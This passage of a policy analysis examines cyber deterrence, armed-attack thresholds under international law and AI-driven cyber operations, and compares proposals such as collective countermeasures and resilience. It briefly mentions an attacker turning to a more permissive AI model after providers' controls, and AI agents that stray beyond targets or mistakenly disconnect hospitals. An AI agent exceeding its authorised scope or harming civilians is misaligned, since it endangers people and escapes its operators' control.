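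Sukin and Hedgecock checked whether this explained the whole difference by comparing the answers with random choices. After a cyberattack by insurgents with Iranian sponsorship, 54 percent of cadets escalated, compared with 43 percent expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, 9 percent escalated, compared with 29 percent expected by chance. Even allowing for chance, the cadets were more willing to escalate after a cyberattack, but they usually chose limited responses and were less likely to choose a physical attack on a state than after an armed attack. Every version of the scenario included 12 casualties, so the study is weak evidence about operations without casualties.

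Surveys also leave out much of what a cabinet considers. Leaders have better intelligence than the public and more reason to worry about what the adversary will do next. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) note in *Responding to Uncertainty* that public opinion may push a government towards conflict or hold it back, but that research on how people react to cyberattacks is still at an early stage.

### What defenders gain from AI

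Lohn examined nine common arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender, along with 48 claims about the nature of cyber conflict. He identified 44 ways AI might change cyber conflict and concluded that there was no single answer. He called the individual assessments preliminary, and he wrote in April 2025, before the main AI-driven operations had become public, so his work is best used as a guide to which effects to look for.

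Defenders have several advantages. They can give their AI systems all the computing power and information they have, while an attacker's agent inside their network has to stay small and avoid detection. AI can also do the long, dull work of checking old software and security settings. Lohn expects this to help small organisations most, including many that run critical infrastructure, because they cannot hire enough specialists.

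Other changes help attackers. Software written with AI gives defenders more to protect, and AI components can be vulnerable themselves. AI may produce fixes faster, but organisations often take much longer to install them because updates can interrupt service. Companies may also remove manual controls once AI runs their equipment. Ukrainian engineers restored power by hand after the 2015 cyberattack, which a utility without manual controls could not do.

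Some developers and governments are trying to give defenders a head start. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain critical software, so they could find and repair weaknesses, and added another 150 organisations in 15 countries in June 2026. DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026) report in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* that NATO uses AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems. These examples show effort, but evidence that the effort has reduced the damage from attacks would be more useful, and there is much less of it.

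Providers can also make attacks harder by refusing to help with them. In the campaign against more than 460 targets, the attacker set up American AI tools but did not use them for attacks. Palo Alto Networks thought that the providers' controls had probably led him to use a more permissive Chinese model. The controls may have reduced his capability, but they did not stop him from trying.

When attempts are cheap, an attacker can undo part of what better defences achieve by trying repeatedly. Suppose the gain of 1 in the last row of the table represents a one-in-three chance of gaining 3. If the attacker makes five independent attempts, at least one will succeed about 87 percent of the time, which raises the expected gain to 2.6. The attempts cost 0.5 in total, so if the expected punishment stays at 2, attacking becomes worthwhile again by about 0.1. At the old cost of 2 each, five attempts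 would have cost 10. In practice, a defence that stops one agent will often stop its copies, and five attempts leave more evidence than one, so this calculation overstates the attacker's advantage.

### Whether the law is what limits punishment

The argument about a widening gap depends on the assumption that victims would punish attackers more severely if the law allowed it. Past cases give some reason to doubt this. Iran did not publicly claim a right of self-defence after Stuxnet wrecked its centrifuges, and British officials did not publicly blame Iran when hackers shut down a power plant. If a victim would in practice impose a penalty of only 4, raising the legal limit from 10 to 20 would not change the penalty.

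The 2026 attacks on American water utilities provide a further test. The United States was already fighting Iran, so the legal limit on force mattered much less than it would in peacetime, yet hackers with suspected links to Iran went ahead. The test is imperfect because American officials disagreed about who was responsible, and a government already under bombardment may have less to fear from further punishment.

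An article in War on the Rocks attributes the limited severity of past cyber operations to a mix of deterrence and tacit bargaining, in which rivals observe limits they have never formally agreed to. Law could still contribute indirectly, as Maass argues, by shaping what each side expects the other to tolerate, but it is probably a minor cause of restraint compared with the fear of a wider conflict.

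Uncertainty about the threshold may itself deter attacks. Suppose the attacker in the third row believes that any penalty will normally be 10, but could be 40 if the victim decides it has suffered an armed attack. If the attacker puts the chance of the heavier penalty above 15 percent, the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain. A month-long national blackout might raise the attacker's estimate that high. A four-day payments failure probably would not, because no government is known to have used force over anything similar.

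Ambiguity is also risky, because an attacker who misjudges a vague threshold may cause a conflict that both sides wanted to avoid. Maass cites the French analyst Bruno Tertrais, who found that red lines often fail because the adversary does not understand what would trigger a response or what the response would be. RUSI (2025) recommends balancing ambiguity with credible signals about which cyber operations might count as a use of force.

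### Why past restraint is only partly reassuring

Victims' restraint so far is consistent with wider research. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) summarises studies based on real incidents, surveys and simulations, which found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation in peace or war. Scholars often explain this by saying that most cyberattacks do too little damage to change the course of a crisis.

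Experiments similarly suggest that people tend to favor restraint. The Monkey Cage (2018) reports a survey in which 800 people chose how to respond to an international crisis. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent preferred minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent chose more aggressive options. Kreps and Schneider also cite war games in which American decision-makers were more likely to ignore cyberattacks than to answer them with military force.

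These findings are reassuring about the risk of war, but less so about deterrence. If victims rarely escalate, attackers have little reason to expect a severe penalty, and that restraint may encourage further operations.

Restraint may also depend on circumstances that could change. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that cyber operations can relieve pressure under some geopolitical conditions and set off a conflict under others. Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* warns that no one has seen such operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed powers of similar strength, and finds no basis in the research for assuming they would be harmless in one.

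### Escalation by accident

Agents create a further danger even if every government wants to avoid war. Lohn expects that more attacks would make it more likely that at least one goes too far. If each operation had a one in 10,000 chance of causing grave harm by mistake, the chance of at least one such accident in a year would be about 1 percent with 100 operations and about 63 percent with 10,000. The true rate is unknown, and accidents with a common cause would not be independent, but the example shows why a record of restraint at low volume may not last at high volume.

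Governments may also let AI agents make decisions because the agents are fast or numerous, rather than because their judgement is good. Lohn thinks AI may be poor at predicting how people in another country will react. A defensive agent could also wrongly disconnect a hospital or a power station, causing the outage it was meant to prevent, and the victim might blame a foreign state.

Misunderstanding is most dangerous when it involves military systems. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, explains that a nuclear-armed state could mistake espionage for an attack on its nuclear forces and then feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost them. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, thinks further entanglement of conventional and nuclear capabilities is apparently inevitable. An AI agent that strayed from a conventional military network might therefore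 reach nuclear systems.

AI could reduce some of these risks. If cyber operations become easier, a government may retaliate with one instead of a missile, which would keep the dispute online. Investigators might also test a captured agent to find out when it would cause damage, and so whether its owner meant to spy or to attack. Lohn cautions that the owner could often update the agent quickly, so investigators might learn little about later plans from how it behaved when captured.

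Accidents can also weaken deterrence. The threat of punishment deters a government only if it believes it can avoid punishment by holding back. A government whose AI agents might cause an outage by mistake cannot be sure of that, even if it orders them only to spy. A victim that often sees such accidents may also find it harder to tell when a deliberate attack has begun.

### Which gaps are widening

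The legal gap is the difference between the harm a state can suffer and the response the law allows. The rules have not become stricter for victims, and the broader definitions of armed attack held by governments such as France and Singapore narrow the gap slightly for states that accept them. AI could plausibly still widen the gap in practice by letting attackers do more harm through operations that each stay below the threshold. Investigators have confirmed too few disabling operations by AI agents to show that this has happened.

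Victims also do far less in response than the law allows, and this response gap is probably growing. Agents can multiply attacks cheaply, while officials still need time to investigate an incident, consult allies and agree on a response. The 150 or so British incidents with suspected state links in one year would be enough to strain that process. No public count shows how many led to a response, and such a count would omit secret responses, so this is a judgement about capacity rather than a measured trend.

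A deterrence gap exists when an attacker expects to gain more than it expects to lose. This gap existed for theft, espionage and small disruptions before AI, and cheap attempts are very likely widening it. The case for such a gap is much weaker for a long shutdown of a national service, because well-defended systems remain difficult to attack successfully, the attacker cannot rule out a forceful response, and no AI-driven operation is known to have caused such a shutdown. A government worried about cheap disruption would therefore currently gain more from better defences and more reliable punishment than from the right to impose a heavier penalty.

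## Proposals to move the threshold or strengthen responses below it

Some governments and scholars would let victims of disabling operations use force more readily. Others would keep the current threshold for armed attack and strengthen the responses below it, put particular services off limits, or make outages too short to be worth causing.

### Declaring a long outage an armed attack

A government that wants a lower threshold can announce one in its national position. Singapore came closest in 2021, when it said that a long-term outage of critical infrastructure might be an armed attack. Other governments could use Gill and Tibori-Szabó's test as a more detailed model. Lowering the threshold this way needs no new treaty, because the accepted meaning of "armed attack" can change if enough states adopt the same interpretation.

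Several governments are revising or drafting their positions. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of a debate on 22 July, records that Italy planned to update its position that year, Estonia was reviewing its own and Mauritius had one awaiting approval. The European Union counted more than 100 states that had published views, alone or through a regional body, which leaves about 90 UN members that have published nothing. Brazil warned that a state's failure to protest does not amount to consent, so supporters of a lower threshold could not claim that the silent states agree with them.

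A declaration would have to specify how long an outage must last. If the minimum were 30 days, an attacker could stop after 29, and a victim would have to wait a month before defending itself. A government could instead use the outage's expected length, but its right to use force would then depend on its own engineers' forecast. A 30-day minimum would also exclude both the four-day payments shutdown and the 12-day failure in the worked case.

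It would also have to name the services it covers. Interface, a think tank, points out that German law designates only some hospitals as critical infrastructure, and that many countries do not publish their lists. An attacker might therefore cross the line unknowingly.

Cuba repeated its objection in the July debate, arguing that a cyber operation lacks the physical characteristics of an armed attack. Israel, which accepts that existing law applies, urged states not to present any one interpretation of it as settled while their views differ so widely. A few governments could lower their own thresholds within months, but general agreement looks unlikely.

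### Letting any use of force trigger self-defence

Other governments could close the threshold gap by adopting the American view that any unlawful use of force may justify self-defence.

This would help the victim of an outage that killed no one only if the outage was a use of force, so it would matter most to a government that also accepted Norway's view that sabotaging a country's banks may be a use of force. That government could claim a right to bomb the state responsible for a payments failure, subject only to necessity and proportionality. Neither Norway nor the United States holds both views.

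The change would also affect conflicts that don't involve computers. With a single threshold, American support for the *contras* might have given Nicaragua a right to strike the United States, so governments that arm rebels abroad would have good reason to object.

A single threshold might even weaken the ban on force. If every use of force could lead to a lawful war, cautious governments would want to define "force" narrowly. Norway, for example, might stop calling bank sabotage a use of force, which would leave the victim with a weaker legal complaint than it has now. The American view is still isolated, and nothing in the July debate suggests that this will soon change.

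### Stronger responses without force

Estonia's proposal for collective countermeasures would let other states act for a victim that cannot act for itself. This appeals to small countries. Kiribati, for example, has 120,000 people and no real army, and it told the July meeting that it could neither prevent nor answer a cyber operation by another state. Governments that support the idea could promise in their national positions to take countermeasures when a victim asks. The drawback is that more states would break their obligations based on an accusation that most of them could not check.

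Faster joint attribution would reduce that problem. Allies could agree in advance what evidence to share and who should examine it, so that they do not have to negotiate during an outage. Ukraine called in July for closer cooperation of this kind. But sharing evidence can expose intelligence sources, and haste makes mistakes more likely.

Critics want more safeguards on attribution. Indonesia asked for attribution based on transparent technical standards, and Cuba complained that no impartial international body exists to establish where an operation came from. Russia wants a norm requiring accusers to provide evidence. These demands are reasonable in principle, but a strict duty to publish evidence would put sources at greater risk.

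Allies could also decide beforehand which operations will bring sanctions or another firm response. Interface proposes seven "red flags" for this purpose, including physical injury, widespread psychological harm, hidden access placed in civilian systems for later disruption, and loss of control over an operation, which would cover AI agents that spread beyond their targets. Some of these operations might also be uses of force or armed attacks, but the proposal does not require allies to classify them that way.

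The payments shutdown would probably raise the flag for psychological harm, which can cover service outages that much of the population notices. That would give the cabinet a reason to respond firmly without claiming that an armed attack had occurred. But a government that publishes such a list and then ignores a clear case will make its later warnings less believable.

### Private firms and attackers' networks

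Governments could also disrupt hostile groups' computers continuously instead of waiting for each attack. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the US government promised to "unleash the private sector" against adversary networks (Paul, Weiss, *White House Establishes Program*, 2026). A presidential memorandum followed on 12 August.

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) lets vetted American companies, under government control, spy on and disrupt the systems of foreign criminal groups. A director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must both review every operation and approve it in writing. The departments may require a company to put up at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract.

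The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack. American officials will therefore have to judge where the lower threshold lies for each operation. Those judgements could be useful evidence of how the United States interprets the law, but only if it publishes them.

The programme covers criminals, not states, although the boundary is loose. It excludes only groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, and officials are to assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This exclusion is narrower than the ban on pursuing any state-associated group that CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026) describes. A gang that takes some orders from an intelligence service and also steals for itself appears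 to remain a permitted target.

The assumption in the memorandum has no effect on international law. If a company disrupts a gang that turns out to work for a foreign state's intelligence service, that state may regard the disruption as an American operation against it. The United States would be responsible for the disruption, because the companies act on the US government's behalf and under its supervision. It would also be responsible if a company's AI agent shut down a hospital in a third country by mistake.

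The programme must comply with America's international obligations, but the memorandum does not explain what would justify entering computers on another state's territory. Such operations are hard to justify as countermeasures when the criminals act without a state's backing, because the United States does not accept that host states have a binding duty to stop them. The United States would need the host's consent, or would have to plead necessity or argue that the disruption does not violate the host's sovereignty.

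Supporters hope companies will bring speed and scale. CSIS cites estimates that cybercrime costs the United States more than $20 billion a year, and thinks a stronger campaign against criminals could also deter states. It also lists serious practical problems. Companies fear prosecution under America's anti-hacking law and retaliation against their staff, particularly by drug cartels. Sorting criminals from state groups could take months, and by then the chance to act may have passed. CSIS recommends starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. The directors' first progress report is due in February 2027.

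In *Fighting AI with AI*, Baldoni (2026) proposes giving companies a more limited advance permission. A company that hosts a dangerous AI agent could immediately suspend it or cut off its access, because the company controls the system. Entering an adversary's or a third country's systems would still require a government's authorisation. Acting only on hosted agents carries much less legal risk than disrupting foreign networks, but it cannot stop an attacker who runs agents on private machines.

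### Agreeing to leave some services alone

States could ban particular operations without deciding whether those operations are armed attacks. They might promise, for example, not to disable another country's electricity, water, hospitals or payment systems in peacetime. To work against AI-driven operations, the promise would have to cover AI agents that choose such targets themselves.

States already have a weak version of this rule. In 2015 they agreed on 11 voluntary norms, one of which is that a state should not damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public. But the norm covers only activity by a state "contrary to its obligations under international law", so it forbids little that the law did not already forbid. It also lets each state decide what counts as critical infrastructure. Because the norm is voluntary, breaking it does not entitle the victim to take countermeasures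 unless the operation also breaches a binding rule.

Any improvement would probably come through the Global Mechanism, a new permanent UN body that held its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July 2026. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reports that the Mechanism's two working groups will both focus on critical infrastructure. Australia and Egypt lead the group on threats, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the group on building states' capacity to protect themselves. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the groups' first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026. According to Interface's *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, the groups are informal and can only make recommendations to the full membership.

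The full membership decides by consensus, which in practice gives every state a veto. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) expects more progress on putting existing commitments into practice, such as a working network of crisis contacts, than on new rules. States can also block outside organisations from taking part, without having to give reasons, and have blocked 50 of the 92 that applied.

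States disagree most deeply over whether to negotiate a new treaty. Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela want new binding rules. Iran argued in July that states would not have negotiated the recent UN convention on cybercrime if existing law had been enough. South Korea, Israel and Ukraine see no need for a new treaty, and Ireland called the idea premature. France gave it low priority and said its keenest supporters were violating existing law.

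Kiribati objected because three years of cybercrime negotiations had taken up most of its small delegation's capacity and left its networks "not one day better defended." Brazil took a middle position, arguing that existing law applies but that states might later need specific binding rules as well.

There is more support for discussing how the present rules apply. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, asked the Mechanism to discuss the ban on force and the right of self-defence, and to work through scenarios involving hospitals, water systems and energy networks. Such talks could produce a clearer voluntary promise about named services. The Lieber Institute observes that states like voluntary norms because they are flexible, and would rather avoid the constraints of legal rules. A voluntary promise is therefore easier to obtain, but also easier to break. If it names specific services, an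 attacker may treat anything left off the list, such as food distribution, as a permitted target.

### Making outages short

A country can reduce the harm from a disabling operation without anyone else's agreement. In the worked case, State A lost about $205 million for each day payments were down. A backup that restored payments after one day instead of 12 would save about $2.26 billion. If State A expected one such attack every 20 years, it could justify spending up to $113 million a year on the backup.

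In Baldoni's account of Ukraine's preparations in 2022, Microsoft detected destructive software in Ukrainian networks hours before Russia's full-scale invasion, warned the government and distributed new protections. Ukraine also moved important government data and services to commercial data centres abroad. To counter faster, AI-driven operations, Csernatoni and Pawlak want the European Union to monitor AI agents in real time and invest in AI defences.

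They also want Europe to depend less on American models. In July 2026 they reported that an American export-control directive had required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which in effect disabled the models for every customer. A payments network that relied on a single foreign model for its defence could suddenly lose access to it for reasons unrelated to any attack.

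The main objection to relying on resilience is that the victim pays for it while the attacker faces no penalty. Poorer countries can afford less of it, and no defence works every time. But resilience measures such as backups also help when a faulty software update causes an outage.

### The case for leaving the threshold where it is

The objections to a broad reading of "armed attack" apply equally to a declared or a single threshold. Even with the limits of necessity and proportionality, a lower threshold would let states respond to some outages with bombs and would give a government that wanted war a pretext that outsiders would struggle to disprove.

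A government that lowered the threshold would have to accept the same rule for its own operations, and many want to keep the option of operations that kill no one. Less than three weeks after American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, *The Case for Cyber Pressure Against Venezuela* (Healey, 2026) proposed a way to press his successors without further strikes. Healey, who helped create the first American military cyber command in 1998, suggested that the United States could lock Venezuelan government systems until it got what it wanted, or repeatedly disrupt the power grid, the state oil company, ports and telecommunications, provided that lawyers did not find the harm to civilians disproportionate.

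Healey's case is partly humanitarian. He considers such pressure "nonlethal, reversible, plausibly deniable, and affordable", and prefers it to air strikes or an invasion. Other scholars doubt that cyber operations can coerce a government, because the victim can repair a weakness once an attacker has used it. Healey answers that Venezuela's defences are poor and that it would probably need more than 100 days to recover fully. He would also limit the demands to things a government might concede, such as releasing political prisoners or paying for oil assets it had nationalised, and he notes that criminals regularly collect ransoms this way.

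Healey admits the campaign would be legally doubtful. It would very probably be unlawful intervention, since its purpose is to force political decisions, and the American forces waiting offshore could also make it a threat of force. But as long as the outages stayed limited, most states would not think Venezuela had a right to respond with force. If the United States had declared that a long outage is an armed attack, a sustained version of the campaign could give Venezuela that right, and Venezuela could ask friendly states to help.

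The present threshold may therefore save lives by giving governments a reason to choose an outage over a missile. That reason would disappear if both carried the same legal risk. Healey acknowledges that adversaries could copy the method, and that China might use it to make small countries stop supporting Taiwan. A high threshold protects strong states' use of attacks that kill no one, and weak states are the most likely targets.

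Lowering the threshold would be a poor remedy for states like Kiribati. Kiribati has no armed forces, so it could use a wider right of self-defence only by persuading an ally to go to war over an outage. It would gain more from help with repairs and from partners willing to penalise the attacker by peaceful means. The worst outages may already qualify as armed attacks if the attacker should have foreseen that many people would die. A lower threshold would mainly add long outages that kill nobody, for which the case for killing in response is weakest.

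### The proposals compared

The ratings in the table are judgements, since no state has tested most of these proposals against a long outage.

| Proposal | Would it restrain attackers? | Risk of escalation | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat a long outage as an armed attack | Perhaps for the longest outages; not for short ones | High | Low overall, though single states can act alone |
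| Let any use of force trigger self-defence | Little, unless "force" also covers lost services | High, including in conventional conflicts | Very low |
| Collective countermeasures, joint attribution and sanctions | Moderately, if governments follow through | Low to moderate | Good among allies; low at the UN |
| Disrupt criminal networks with private firms | Possibly criminals; states only indirectly | Moderate, because of mistaken targets and state links | Not needed to start; host states may object |
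| Ban attacks on named services | Modestly, if the ban is voluntary | Low | Fair for a voluntary promise; low for a treaty |
| Build resilience | Yes, by reducing what an attack achieves | Very low | Not needed |
| Leave the threshold unchanged | No new effect on attackers; keeps a limit on victims | Low | Not needed |
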